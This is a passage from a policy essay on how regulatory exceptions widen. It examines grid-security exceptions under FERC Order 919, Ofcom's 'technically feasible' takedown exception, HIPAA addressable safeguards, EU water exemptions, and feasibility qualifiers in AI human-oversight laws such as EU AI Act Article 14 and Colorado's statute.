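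Supporters of the new phrase disagreed about how often utilities would use it. NERC and MISO expected no increase in exceptions. EEI thought utilities would need more of them as standards began to require functions that some new equipment lacked. It gave the example of protective relays, which disconnect parts of the grid when they detect a fault. It also described a utility installing a new door-control panel in a newly secured area and needing the same exception as before. The exception was originally justified by old equipment with years of life left, which does not describe a panel bought this year. It is still justified if no compliant panel is on the market, but someone should have to check.

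FERC accepted that utilities still needed an exception and that the procedure was too slow, but it rejected the argument that audits would provide enough oversight. Audits would not reliably show how many exceptions utilities were claiming, for which requirements, or what they were doing instead. The six newly excepted requirements had no track record. NERC had argued that its phrase "does not act like an exception", because utilities would still have to meet the underlying security objective. FERC pointed out that no standard or rule expressly said so. The duty to provide an alternative appeared only in NERC's petition and comments.

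FERC approved the standards with the new phrase, but ordered NERC to set up a programme to govern its use. NERC must write clear criteria for claiming the exception, documenting it and providing alternative mitigation, and may put them in the standards, its procedural rules or separate guidance. Utilities must report each use, including the requirement concerned, why they need the exception and what they are doing instead. NERC must then give FERC anonymised totals every year.

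| | Procedure approved in 2010 | NERC's proposal | Order 919 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside approval | Required | None | None |
| Compensating measure | Equal or greater protection | Promised, but not in the standards | An explicit duty, with criteria from NERC |
| Date for ending the exception | Required unless the utility justifies having none | None | Not among the required elements |
| What regulators learn | Every request, with reasons | What audits find | Every exception claimed, with reasons |

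This is close to what the utility Portland General Electric suggested in its comments, and it seems a reasonable compromise. Regulators refused few requests when approval was required, at least in 2024, and the visible value of approval came mostly from making utilities explain themselves and letting regulators count the results. Reporting keeps both benefits, and can also help regulators notice if claims suddenly multiply or if one utility relies on the exception far more than its neighbours.

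The compromise still gives up some protection. A regional body could ask for a stronger compensating measure before approving an exception, but an auditor may discover that a measure is weak only after the utility has relied on it for years. The order also does not require a plan for ending the exception or a senior manager's signature, although NERC could add both. Without them, the most likely failure is that a truthfully claimed exception continues indefinitely because nobody has a reason to revisit it.

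Without approval, utilities also lose their safe harbour, so they bear the risk that an auditor will later reject their claim or their substitute, a risk EEI and others complained about in 2009. NERC says a utility must demonstrate the system's limitation when auditors ask. Morgan Lewis advises clients to keep evidence of the limitation, the alternative measures and how well those measures work. The firm also warns that a utility may need documents from its suppliers at very short notice during an audit, and that failing to demonstrate compliance often leads to a finding of non-compliance. Self-implementation therefore saves a careful utility less work than it might seem to.

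### What NERC has done since

Order 919 took effect on 26 May 2026. The revised standards become mandatory on 1 July 2028, but utilities may adopt them from late November 2026, six months after the order took effect. FERC told NERC to have the programme ready by then.

To prepare, NERC has posted updated worksheets for auditing the revised standards, according to ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP August 2026 Update Letter* (2026). It also scheduled a public webinar for 7 December, followed by four days of private meetings with individual utilities. ReliabilityFirst lists "per system capability" reporting among the topics.

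NERC does not appear to have published the criteria by early December, and neither of ReliabilityFirst's letters mentions them. If they were not ready, a utility that adopted the standards at the first opportunity could already be using the exception without knowing exactly what it must report or provide instead. There may be few early adopters, and the webinar may clarify much of this. FERC will have to wait longer for evidence of how utilities use the exception, because NERC's first annual report is not due until a year after the standards become mandatory, in July 2029.

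## How exceptions widen through product design, optional safeguards and routine use

An exception can grow to cover much more than the obstacle that justified it. A company might design a product that cannot comply, firms might treat a conditional safeguard as voluntary, or governments might grant exemptions so routinely that the original duty applies almost nowhere. Online messaging, American health records and European rivers each provide a case. The evidence is weakest for product design, where critics have identified an incentive but have not shown a company acting on it. The number of exceptions can also fall, as it did on the North American power grid when NERC moved to a new version of its standards.

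### Messages that a company cannot delete

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires online services to take down illegal content swiftly once they know about it. Ofcom, the communications regulator, recommends ways to do this in its *Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2025). Under the codes, a company that follows the recommended measures counts as complying with the related duties, which is known as a safe harbour. A company may use another method, but it must record what it did and why that meets the duty.

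Ofcom finished these codes in December 2024. One measure requires every service on which users share content to take down illegal material swiftly "unless it is currently not technically feasible for them to achieve this outcome". A service that cannot remove content therefore keeps its safe harbour. The measure does not require the service to report that it is relying on the exception or to plan for when removal becomes possible.

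The exception matters most for messaging services with end-to-end encryption, which lets only the people in a conversation, and not the company carrying the messages, read them. According to Ofcom's *Service design and user choice*, which gives the reasoning behind the codes, WhatsApp said it could not delete messages stored on users' phones or on another company's back-up servers, even after a user had reported them. It could, however, ban members of a group or disband the group.

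Whether removal is impossible depends on whether the baseline is the product as it exists or one the company could build. WhatsApp already lets people delete a message they have sent for everyone in a chat, and lets group administrators do the same with other members' messages. Its software can therefore remove a message from someone else's phone when a user tells it to, and WhatsApp could presumably build a version in which the company gave that instruction. Users might reasonably object to a design that let the company delete things from their phones, but engineers could still build it.

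In Ofcom's exception, the words "currently" and "for them" tie feasibility to the service as its owner has built it. Ofcom said it added the exception because some services "are configured in such a way" that they cannot take content down. The European taskforce that examined ChatGPT took nearly the opposite view and expected companies to plan for compliance at the design stage.

Ofcom was much stricter about reviewing content that users report. When someone reports a WhatsApp contact or group, the company receives up to the last five messages from it. Ofcom concluded that encrypted services can examine reported messages without breaking their encryption, and that a service whose complaints system does not allow this should redesign that system. It judged the cost proportionate, partly because some encrypted services already work this way. The baseline for review is therefore what a comparable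 service has achieved, and a company cannot use its own configuration as an excuse.

An encrypted service that cannot remove a message should still review what users report, and the Act separately requires it to report child sexual abuse material to the National Crime Agency. If it is large or carries several kinds of risk, it should also set targets for how quickly and accurately it reviews suspected child sexual abuse material and content from banned terrorist organisations. But the takedown measure doesn't specify a substitute for removal. Under another measure, every service should remove the accounts of banned terrorist organisations. For other illegal content, WhatsApp's practice of banning users and disbanding groups was largely its own choice.

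### The critics and Ofcom's reply

Ofcom's 2023 consultation draft had no such exception. Kinsella (2025), in *Ofcom publishes weakened Illegal Content Codes*, objected that Ofcom had refused to strengthen other measures because large changes would need another consultation, yet had made this change. Kinsella, who writes for the campaign group Clean Up The Internet, also noted that Ofcom attributed the change to a "small number" of services but named only WhatsApp.

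Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2025), a reply to questions about the decision, partly explains how it was made. A senior board approved the change on 12 September 2024, but the WhatsApp letter that Ofcom cites for the claim of infeasibility is dated 22 November, ten weeks later. Ofcom explained that it had asked WhatsApp which confidential information it could publish and that the letter was the reply, so WhatsApp had presumably made the claim earlier. Ofcom withheld its legal advice and most of the letter, and would neither confirm nor deny that it held notes of any meetings with WhatsApp about the claim. It had legal grounds for doing so, but the public cannot check the evidence for an exception that applies to every service in the country.

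Critics worried mainly about how companies would respond to the exception. In *Holes not fixed*, published the week the codes reached Parliament, the children's rights charity 5Rights Foundation warned that the exception could discourage companies from inventing better ways to remove illegal content. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity that finds child sexual abuse images and helps remove them, called the wording a "blatant get-out clause" in a letter to the prime minister. IWF (2025) predicted that platforms would escape the duty by not looking for ways to remove content. Kinsella argued that companies might even adopt technology that makes removal infeasible, which would reverse the Act's aim of "safety by design".

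Suppose a messaging company is choosing between a design that lets it delete reported images and one that doesn't. Under the first, Ofcom can fine it for deleting them too slowly. Under the second, it only has to review them. The exception makes the second design more attractive, though probably not by much. Most of the expense of moderation comes from deciding whether something is illegal, which the company has to do under either design, and deleting the image afterwards is cheap.

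Encryption reduces a company's duties more by hiding messages from it than by qualifying it for the feasibility exception. The duty to review applies only when a service has "reason to suspect" that something is illegal. A company that can't see its users' messages will suspect little beyond what those users report, as Ofcom acknowledged. This would remain true even if Ofcom deleted the feasibility exception.

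In February 2025, several charities, including the NSPCC and Barnardo's, wrote jointly to two cabinet ministers. The Independent's *Children will be ‘left exposed to sexual abuse online’* quotes them describing an "unacceptable loophole". They gave the example of a child who is sent a nude image of themselves by someone trying to extort them. On some services, the child could not be confident that reporting the image would get it removed.

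Figueiredo (2025) reports in *Online platforms must tackle illegal content in private messages, UK's Ofcom says* that Ofcom replied on 18 February that the law requires the measures in its codes to be technically feasible. Ofcom said it expected the "vast majority" of platforms to be able to take content down, and promised to hold them to account if they didn't.

The legal point is fair, since Ofcom could not have recommended something impossible, but the Act leaves the baseline open and Ofcom chose the most lenient one available. The point about the vast majority is less reassuring because it is about platforms rather than people or messages. One of the few exceptions could be WhatsApp, one of the most widely used services in Britain.

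None of this shows that a company has exploited the exception. The most useful evidence would be about timing, and the available evidence favours the companies. WhatsApp finished introducing end-to-end encryption in 2016, seven years before the Online Safety Act. Its owner, Meta, announced in 2019 that it would make the same protection standard on Messenger, and did so in December 2023, after Parliament had passed the Act but a year before the exception appeared. A clear case of exploitation would be a service that could remove messages in 2024 and has since given up that ability without improving its users' security. Such a case might be hard to find because no one has to report using the exception.

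### The privacy case, and a narrower exception

The main argument for leaving encrypted services alone is security. Technology companies say that criminals and authoritarian governments could also use any way in created for the police. Encryption protects ordinary users from both, and a country cannot easily weaken it only for suspects.

Index on Censorship's *Breaking Encryption is Legally Unworkable* (2025) argues that if Ofcom forced a single service to scan messages, people sending illegal material would move to another, so Ofcom would probably have to order every service to scan at once. Services might then withdraw end-to-end encryption from Britain. Index on Censorship cites Apple, which stopped offering it to British users for some kinds of iCloud data after the government secretly demanded access.

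This is a serious argument against compelling companies to scan private messages. It is a weaker defence of the takedown exception, which concerns material that a user has already chosen to show the company. The argument also rests on the harm that compliance would do to security, but the exception refers only to technical feasibility. If security is the real reason for the exception, its drafters could include security risk as an explicit ground.

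In November 2026 Ofcom finished a package of new measures, which the government put before Parliament on 16 November. Martin (2026) reports in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* that the rules will not apply where they would "materially compromise the security" of a service. High cost or the need to change a design will not be enough on its own to exempt a service. A company could therefore no longer rely simply on having built its service in a certain way. Martin does not mention the 2024 takedown exception, which may still follow the older wording.

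The package also supplies part of what the takedown measure lacked. Murray (2026) explains in *Updates to Ofcom’s Online Safety Codes of Practice*, the minister's statement to Parliament, that services should ban users who share child sexual abuse material. Encrypted services can use such bans as a substitute, and WhatsApp said in 2024 that it already did. For encrypted group chats, Ofcom's revised guidance lets companies judge a whole group by its name, picture or description in some circumstances, although Ofcom accepts that this may interfere significantly with privacy. If Parliament approves, the rules will take effect in February 2027.

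Ofcom still uses the older phrase "where technically feasible". Its *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026) recommends that services use hash matching "where technically feasible" to detect intimate images shared without consent. Hash matching software turns a known image into a digital fingerprint and looks for the same fingerprint among new uploads. In September Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to prepare.

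| Measure | When a service is excused | Effect on an encrypted messaging service |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing reported content (2024) | No feasibility exception | It may have to redesign its complaints system |
| Taking down illegal content (2024) | Removal is "currently not technically feasible" | It may leave the content in place |
| Matching intimate images (June 2026) | Matching is not technically feasible | None for private messages, because the measure covers only public content |
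| New measures (November 2026) | They would materially compromise security | Cost or redesign is not a sufficient excuse alone |

The phrase "technically feasible" probably does less harm in the intimate-image measure than in the takedown measure. Hash matching is an established technique, and the intimate-image measure covers only content that users share publicly, where encryption is rarely an obstacle. But Ofcom still does not say whether a service must use any technique that works or only those already common in the industry. The IWF raised this question in its response to a consultation on Ofcom's separate power to order scanning. It wanted the phrase to include innovative measures as well as established ones.

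That separate power, in section 121 of the Act, might eventually matter more than any of the codes. It allows Ofcom to order a company to use accredited software to find child sexual abuse material, even in private messages. Martin reports that the government's standards for accrediting such software came into force only in September 2026, and that Ofcom had not announced accrediting any tool. Ofcom cannot issue such an order until it accredits a tool, so companies have none to resist as infeasible.

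### Safeguards that American health firms treat as optional

An exception can also widen without any change to a product, if the people who apply it stop reading its conditions. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) believes this has happened to its Security Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). Most hospitals, doctors and insurers have had to follow the rule, which covers the security of electronic health records, since 2005.

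The rule divides its detailed safeguards into "required" and "addressable". A firm must adopt every required safeguard. For an addressable one, such as encrypting stored records or logging users off automatically, it must do the following:

1. Assess whether the safeguard is "reasonable and appropriate" for its own circumstances, including its size, its equipment, the cost and the risks to patients' data.
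2. Adopt the safeguard if it is.
3. Otherwise, write down why not, and adopt an equivalent alternative if that is reasonable and appropriate.

An addressable safeguard is therefore not optional, but the conditions for omitting it are lenient. The firm itself decides whether the safeguard is reasonable, and it can consider cost from the start. A substitute is required only if it is reasonable too, so in principle a firm could conclude that it needs neither. It has to keep its written reasons for six years but doesn't have to send them to anyone.

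HHS had a sensible reason for making encryption addressable. When it wrote the rule in 2003, small medical practices had no simple way to exchange encrypted email with patients. The flexibility let large hospitals adopt encryption first, and a practice that found it unreasonable in 2005 was supposed to reconsider as products improved.

In January 2025 HHS proposed to end the distinction between required and addressable safeguards and make nearly all of them mandatory. It said some firms were treating addressable safeguards as optional, and some even treated the broader standard behind a safeguard as optional. HHS said this reading was wrong and had weakened security.

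HHS drew on its experience of investigations and audits, and did not estimate how many firms had misread the rule. Its earlier audits of 166 healthcare providers, insurers and similar organisations, in 2016 and 2017, offer some indirect support. Only 14% were substantially meeting their duty to analyse the risks to their data, and a firm that has not analysed its risks has no sound basis for deciding that encryption is unreasonable. But the audits did not examine how firms had decided about each addressable safeguard, so they are clearer evidence of neglect than of misuse of the exception.

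Individual cases suggest the same. Lifespan, a hospital group in Rhode Island, paid about $1 million in 2020 after a thief took an unencrypted laptop with data on more than 20,000 patients. Lifespan had not used the exception. According to HHS, it had decided that encrypting its laptops was reasonable and appropriate, but had not done it.

A case involving MD Anderson, a cancer centre in Texas, did more to weaken the rule. In 2012 and 2013 the centre lost an unencrypted laptop and two unencrypted memory sticks holding data on about 35,000 people, and HHS imposed a $4.3 million penalty. A federal appeals court threw out the penalty in 2021, partly because the rule requires only "a mechanism" to encrypt data. MD Anderson had met that requirement by giving staff encryption tools and telling them to use them. The court declined to read the rule as also requiring the centre to make sure every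 device was encrypted. Even a firm that accepted the addressable safeguard might therefore have to do less than HHS had assumed.

The proposal would keep some exceptions to encryption but define them closely. A firm could leave data unencrypted if its existing equipment did not support encryption and it had a written plan to move to equipment that did. Other exceptions would cover emergencies, certain medical devices and patients who ask for an unencrypted copy of their records. For most of these exceptions, a firm would have to document the exception when it arose, put compensating measures in place and review those measures at least once a year. This resembles the grid procedure of 2010, except that nobody outside the firm would have to approve the exception.

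Hospitals objected strongly to the proposal, which HHS expected to cost about $9 billion in the first year and $6 billion in each of the next four. Industry groups argued that small and rural hospitals could not afford it, that the deadlines were too short, and that it conflicted with a 2021 law requiring HHS to give firms credit for recognised security practices. In February 2025, a coalition that included CHIME, an association of healthcare technology executives, asked the new Trump administration to withdraw the proposal. More than 100 organisations repeated the request that December.

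The proposal's cost is a real difficulty, but it comes partly from new duties, such as regular compliance audits and tests for weaknesses in computer networks, as well as from ending the addressable category. HHS could drop some of those duties and still make encryption mandatory. During 2025 the department neither adopted nor withdrew the proposal, and its regulatory agenda listed May 2026 as the target for a final rule.

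### European waters, where exemption is normal

The EU's Water Framework Directive of 2000 required governments to bring rivers, lakes, coastal waters and groundwater to "good status" by 2015. For a river, this means that its wildlife, chemistry and flow differ only slightly from what they would be without human disturbance.

A government can postpone the deadline for a particular stretch of water on three grounds: "technical feasibility", "disproportionately expensive" improvements, or natural conditions that slow recovery. It can instead set a lower target if human activity has changed the water so much that achieving good status would be infeasible or disproportionately expensive, but it must review this target every six years. Other exemptions cover temporary events such as floods, and new projects of overriding public interest.

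The exemptions were part of a political bargain. The European Parliament wanted binding targets and short deadlines, while national governments, negotiating in the Council of the EU, wanted more time and discretion. In 2000 they agreed on 15 years, with up to two six-year extensions. They also agreed that governments would protect surface waters "with the aim of achieving" good status, which Parliament could read as a duty and governments as an aspiration. The directive never defines "disproportionately expensive". The bargain resembles Justice Rehnquist's account of how "feasible" got into American safety law, although here both sides also won something definite.

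Later interpretation made the duty stricter. In a 2015 case about plans to deepen the River Weser in Germany for larger ships, the EU's Court of Justice held that the targets are binding, and that a government must refuse permission for a project that would make a body of water worse or endanger its target, unless an exemption applies. It also held that water counts as worse as soon as any one measure of its quality falls by a class. Once a missed target could stop a construction project, governments had more reason to use the exemptions.

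Guidance on cost was also stricter than the directive's wording. The Commission and national officials agreed in 2003 that an improvement's measured costs should exceed its benefits by an appreciable and reasonably certain margin before it counts as disproportionately expensive. This is similar to the British test of gross disproportion, but the guidance is not binding.

In February 2025, about a decade after the original deadline, the Commission found that the governments' latest plans exempted a large majority of water bodies and contained more exemptions than the previous plans. Only 39.5% of surface waters had reached good ecological status, compared with 39.1% six years earlier.

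These figures do not show how many of the exemptions are due to technical infeasibility, because governments can also cite cost or natural conditions, sometimes giving more than one ground for the same river. A count of exempt waters also includes both lakes that need a few more years and lakes whose governments have given up on good status. When the Commission reviewed the first plans in 2012, it was already concerned about the number of exemptions and how governments justified them. Poor justification is better evidence of misuse than a high total, which could simply be the result of an unrealistic original deadline.

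Governments have a reasonable case for delay in restoring lakes, rivers and groundwater. Phosphorus from old sewage and fertiliser can stay in a lake bed and keep feeding algae for decades after the pollution stops. Nitrate can take as long to move through groundwater. Removing dams and restoring river banks is expensive and often requires land owned by farmers. Natural conditions are a separate ground for delay because more spending cannot make a lake recover immediately.

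The way the EU measures success also hides some progress, because a body of water generally gets the grade of its worst element. If a river's fish and plants recover to a good standard but its phosphorus remains slightly too high, the river is still rated below good. The rise of 0.4 percentage points therefore understates what governments have achieved, perhaps by a lot.

But neither the lag in nature nor the scoring explains why governments never took some measures. A lake cannot begin its slow recovery until someone reduces the pollution, so every postponement on grounds of cost delays the recovery. A government that postponed cheap measures in 2009 might later be able to say truthfully that natural conditions prevent recovery in time. Such a government stretches its exception just as a utility does when it buys another controller without the required protection.

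Publicity has not stopped the exemptions from widening. Governments must explain each one in a published plan, which is more than WhatsApp or an American hospital has to do. The exemptions also built up over many years, unlike the presidential exemptions from American air pollution limits, so critics have had plenty of time to read the reasons and object. The Commission can take a government to court, but that is slow and would be hard to do for thousands of separate stretches of water. If regulators cannot refuse a claim for exemption, they may end up with thorough records while few people meet the duty.

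The time limit may have more effect. Extensions based on technical feasibility or cost run out in 2027, but those based on natural conditions can continue. A government that misses that deadline will have to argue that only natural conditions now prevent the water from meeting its target, or set a lower target and justify it. Claims of infeasibility could therefore fall sharply after 2027 even if the condition of the water barely changes. A sudden rise in claims about natural conditions would be a sign that governments were relabelling old exemptions, especially for rivers where they had not yet taken the planned measures.

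The latest amendments, which Parliament and the Council agreed in outline in September 2025 for adoption in 2026, add new pollutants to the lists that governments must control and give them until 2039 to meet the new limits. They also create two exceptions to the ban on worsening water quality. One covers short-term harm from which the water recovers, and the other covers moving polluted water or sediment without adding to the pollution. Neither requires a government to show that anything is infeasible. A builder who needs to lower the water table for a few months may have good reason to want the first exception, since the Weser judgment could otherwise have blocked quite minor works. But some projects that needed a justification under the older exemptions will no longer need one.

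## The qualifiers in laws on human oversight of AI

How far an exception can widen depends partly on what its wording limits. In a law on human oversight of AI, a qualifier such as "technically feasible" can limit:

- the duty itself, so that an excused party owes none of the original requirement;
- the method, so that the party must reach the same result in another way;
- the degree, so that the party still owes something, but less;
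- the date, so that the party owes everything, but later.

Similar wording can have different effects. In Colorado's 2024 act, "technically feasible" limited the duty to provide human review. In the EU's AI Act, it limits only one method of oversight. In South Korea's AI Basic Act, a similar phrase limits the duty to explain a system's results but not the duty to supervise it. The table also covers the GDPR, California's privacy regulations and a White House memo on how federal agencies use AI.

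| Law and requirement | Qualifier | What it limits | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: oversight measures built into the system | "when technically feasible" | Method | Measures that the deployer carries out |
| EU AI Act: what overseers must be able to do | "as appropriate and proportionate" | Degree | Enough for effective oversight |
| EU AI Act: two-person check of biometric matches | Where a law considers it "disproportionate" | That one duty | Ordinary oversight |
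| EU AI Act: all duties for high-risk systems | Postponed start | Date | Full duties from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Colorado, 2024: human review | "if technically feasible" | The duty | An automated appeal |
| Colorado, 2026: human review | "to the extent commercially reasonable" | Degree, perhaps down to nothing | A way to correct wrong data |
| GDPR: human intervention | None | – | – |
| California: appeal to a human reviewer | None | – | – |
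| South Korea: explanation of results | As far as technically possible | Explanation only | Human supervision |
| US federal agencies: human review and appeal | "when appropriate" | The duty | No substitute named |

### Two readings of Article 14

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. Apart from outright bans, its strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring, lending and policing, and AI safety components in products such as lifts. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites an official estimate that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. The act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system or puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it.

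The first paragraph of the EU AI Act's *Article 14 Human Oversight* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. This duty has no feasibility exception. The third paragraph lets providers meet it by building oversight measures into the system "when technically feasible", by identifying measures that are "appropriate to be implemented by the deployer", or by doing both.

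If the system rejects job applicants, the provider could build it to hold each rejection until a recruiter releases it, or could tell employers to have a recruiter read a sample of the rejections every day.

On a narrow reading, "when technically feasible" affects only whether the safeguard is built into the software or carried out by employers. A provider that cannot build one in must find one that employers can carry out. If neither kind would make oversight effective, the provider cannot lawfully put the system on the market.

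Read broadly, the phrase lets the provider pass the problem to the employer. Suppose a provider says it cannot build in a pause, and its instructions tell employers to have trained staff check every rejection. One employer has two recruiters to check 5,000 rejections a day. The provider has identified a measure, and the employer has assigned competent people, as Article 26 of the act requires, so both can say they did their part even though nobody effectively oversees the system.

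The narrow reading fits the wording better. The legislators attached the phrase to one of the two methods, not to the main duty. They also required the other method to be appropriate for the deployer, and an instruction that no employer could follow is hardly appropriate. Article 26 also contains no feasibility exception for deployers, who must follow the provider's instructions and give their overseers the necessary training, authority and support. An employer that cannot staff the checks should therefore not use the system, or should at least use it on fewer applicants.

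Article 14 also requires oversight to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". This most naturally means that a more autonomous system needs stronger oversight, so a company that argued its system was too autonomous to oversee would be reversing the rule's meaning.

The wide reading has some support, though. Article 8 lets providers take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art" when they meet the high-risk requirements, so a provider could argue that oversight only has to be as effective as current techniques allow. Article 26 also preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources, which an employer might cite to defend having only two recruiters.

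In an opinion quoted by Laux and Ruschemeier, the European Parliament noted that relying on a "human in the loop" to correct errors "is not feasible in all cases". The Parliament concluded that high-risk systems needed safety by design and meaningful oversight by trained people, and it did not treat the infeasibility as a reason to excuse anyone. A human in the loop takes part in individual decisions, which Article 14 does not require for most systems. Evidence that nobody can approve each decision therefore doesn't show that nobody can monitor the system or stop it.

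The feasibility phrase might even add to the provider's duties. Article 14 allows "either one or both" types of measure, so a provider could apparently leave all the measures to the deployer even when it could easily have built one in. But Article 9 of the act requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", and to use other controls for the risks that remain. A provider that could have built in the pause, but relied on instructions because they were cheaper, would have trouble justifying that under Article 9.

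No court has had to choose between these readings, because the duties do not apply yet. Providers will choose first, since they assess their own compliance, without an outside body, for most of the high-risk uses listed in the act, including hiring and lending. A provider must keep a written assessment of the oversight measures its system needs, and must demonstrate compliance if a national authority makes a reasoned request. This puts the burden of proof on the provider, which is better than Colorado's 2024 clause, but an authority might not ask until something has gone wrong.

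### What legal scholars doubt

Some legal scholars worry less about the feasibility phrase than about whether the duty works at all. Article 14 obliges providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, and they argue that the duty should fall on another company, either instead of the provider or alongside it.

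The bias occurs at the deployer, where people use the system. According to psychological research, it stems from motivation and how work is organised as well as from a product's design. The hiring system's provider can display a warning about over-reliance, but it can't give a recruiter more time for each file. Laux and Ruschemeier note that legislators discussed moving much of the responsibility for oversight to deployers, but the final wording of Article 14 does not reflect this.

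They also expect the awareness duty to be hard to enforce. To prove automation bias, an authority would have to show that an overseer trusted the system more than was justified, but many decisions have no known right answer. For example, there may be no correct ranking of 200 job applicants to compare with the one the recruiter accepted.

Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025), by the legal scholars Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto, is more sceptical. They argue that Article 14 presumes people have "almost superhuman capacities" to monitor, interpret and stop systems, and that oversight may become "an empty shell" when people supervise something they do not fully understand. If they are right, few companies will need to claim that oversight is infeasible, because a company could name an overseer, train them and keep the records, and an inspector might find nothing missing.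 However, the word "effectively" in Article 14 gives an authority a basis for looking beyond the records, if it has some way to measure effectiveness.

### The other qualifiers in Article 14

The fourth paragraph requires a provider to enable overseers to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and bring the system to a safe halt. This requirement applies "as appropriate and proportionate".

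Some flexibility makes sense, because a system that controls a lift needs an emergency stop and one that marks essays one at a time hardly does. But proportionality in EU law usually involves weighing a measure's burden against its purpose, so providers will be able to argue that an oversight measure costs too much. The duty of effective oversight is unqualified, so it should still set a minimum.

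Legislators also lowered the level of understanding expected of overseers. The Commission's 2021 proposal would have required them to "fully understand" a system's capacities and limitations. The final text requires them to "properly understand" the relevant ones. The new wording is more realistic for large neural networks, which even their developers do not fully understand, but it will be easier to satisfy with a short training course.

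The exception in the fifth paragraph concerns remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats it as "disproportionate". Those are probably the main uses of such systems, so most use could be exempt. However, a legislature must grant the exception in a public law, so a police force cannot exempt itself. The other paragraphs of Article 14 also continue to apply.

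The EU has postponed the high-risk duties, mainly because the technical standards were late, and this delay is the largest qualifier so far. The duties will start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The wording of Article 14 has not changed since its adoption, but the delay excuses every provider, including those that could have complied on time.

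The act also exempts systems already on the market when the high-risk duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. As adopted, though, it set a 2030 compliance deadline for such systems if they were meant for public authorities. Providers therefore have some reason to launch early and avoid significant redesigns. American power companies have a similar incentive to keep an old controller when replacing it would end an exception.

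Article 14 does not define "technically feasible". The act requires the Commission to write guidelines on the high-risk requirements, and the European standards bodies have been drafting standards that cover human oversight. If a provider follows a standard that the EU has formally recognised, authorities must presume that it complies with the requirements the standard covers. The committees that write the standard could therefore decide in practice what counts as feasible. Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that standards will resolve all the value judgements the act leaves open. They suggest that the standards should at least refer to current research on automation bias, so that the expected safeguards improve as the evidence improves.

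### Colorado changes its test

In 2024 the Colorado General Assembly required an appeal that "must, if technically feasible, allow for human review", except when an appeal was not in the person's best interest, for instance because delay might endanger their life. The legislature replaced this rule in May 2026. From January 2027 a company must offer, on request, "an opportunity for meaningful human review and reconsideration" of an adverse decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

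Replacing "technically" with "commercially" lets companies argue about cost, which the older wording probably did not. Replacing "if" with "to the extent" turns a yes-or-no test into a matter of degree. Under the older wording, a lender that could review some appeals could not easily say that human review was infeasible. It can now argue that it can reasonably review only some of them. The legislature may have made this change to stop companies from refusing every review because they could not afford them all, and the wording supports that reading too.

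The new law makes it easier for a company to excuse itself from human review, but it also defines review more strictly. The 2024 act did not say what review involved, so an untrained clerk who glanced at a file might have satisfied it. The new definition, which covers the reviewer's training, authority and use of evidence, rules that out.

The legislature replaced the act for reasons much broader than this clause. Governor Jared Polis signed the original with reservations, and the legislature later postponed its start from February to June 2026, according to Workforce Bulletin's *Colorado's Historic SB 24-205 Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with AI*. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes Polis's complaint about a "complex compliance regime", strong opposition from industry, and a lawsuit by the AI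 company x.AI. Polis formed a working group, which proposed the revisions. None of this explains why the legislature chose "commercially reasonable" for human review in particular.

The new law drops the older duties to manage risk and assess impacts, so the right to human review is now one of the main protections left. That right has large gaps that do not depend on feasibility. The law excludes activities related to preventing fraud and money laundering, treats many insurers as already compliant, and exempts most work by healthcare organisations subject to federal privacy rules. A customer who loses a bank account because software flagged it for possible fraud may have no right to a review, even if one would cost little.

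### The attorney general's draft rules

The law leaves "commercially reasonable" undefined and requires Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, to adopt rules on human review by 1 January 2027. His office filed a draft in August 2026. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would have companies weigh these factors together, with none of them decisive:

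- the type of review needed;
- how much harm the decision does;
- whether the harm is reversible;
- how much a look at the available evidence would add;
- the company's size and capacity;
- the extra cost and technical feasibility of the review;
- the availability of qualified reviewers.

The second and third factors make the phrase closer to a safety test than it usually is in American commercial law. Technical feasibility remains, but only as half of one factor.

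The draft also resolves a question that the 2024 clause left open. The company must prove with "specific evidence" that a review is not commercially reasonable. If a decision severely and irreversibly denies someone a basic human need, the draft presumes that review is reasonable. A company can rebut this by showing that a review is technically or financially impossible or could not change the outcome. A tenant facing eviction might therefore have a much stronger claim than someone refused a credit card.

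The Colorado Department of Law gives the example of a landlord that uses software to decide which leases to renew. The software counts a tenant's past violations of the rental agreement but has no record that investigations cleared the tenant of some of them. Running the software again wouldn't help, because it would still lack that information. A meaningful review has to consider the tenant's evidence.

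Two parts of the draft look easy to exploit. A company largely controls the availability of qualified reviewers, because it decides how many to hire and train. If it never trains anyone, it can truthfully report a shortage. The rule should at least distinguish between a general shortage and one that the company created. A company could also argue that a review "could not change" the outcome because its software is accurate, even though the review is supposed to determine whether the software was right.

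The draft treats common industry practice as probably good enough for a different duty, checking the identity of people who make requests. Industry practice is not among the seven factors for human review. If it were, an industry in which nobody offered reviews could cite that as proof that reviews were unreasonable.

Other parts of the draft would make each review more expensive. "Whenever feasible", the reviewer should not be the original decision-maker or that person's subordinate, which puts a second feasibility exception inside the first. The company must protect reviewers from retaliation, and reviewers may not be assisted by automated decision systems. The ban on automated assistance should reduce rubber-stamping, but it also makes reviews slower, which gives a company with many appeals a better argument that the reviews are commercially unreasonable.

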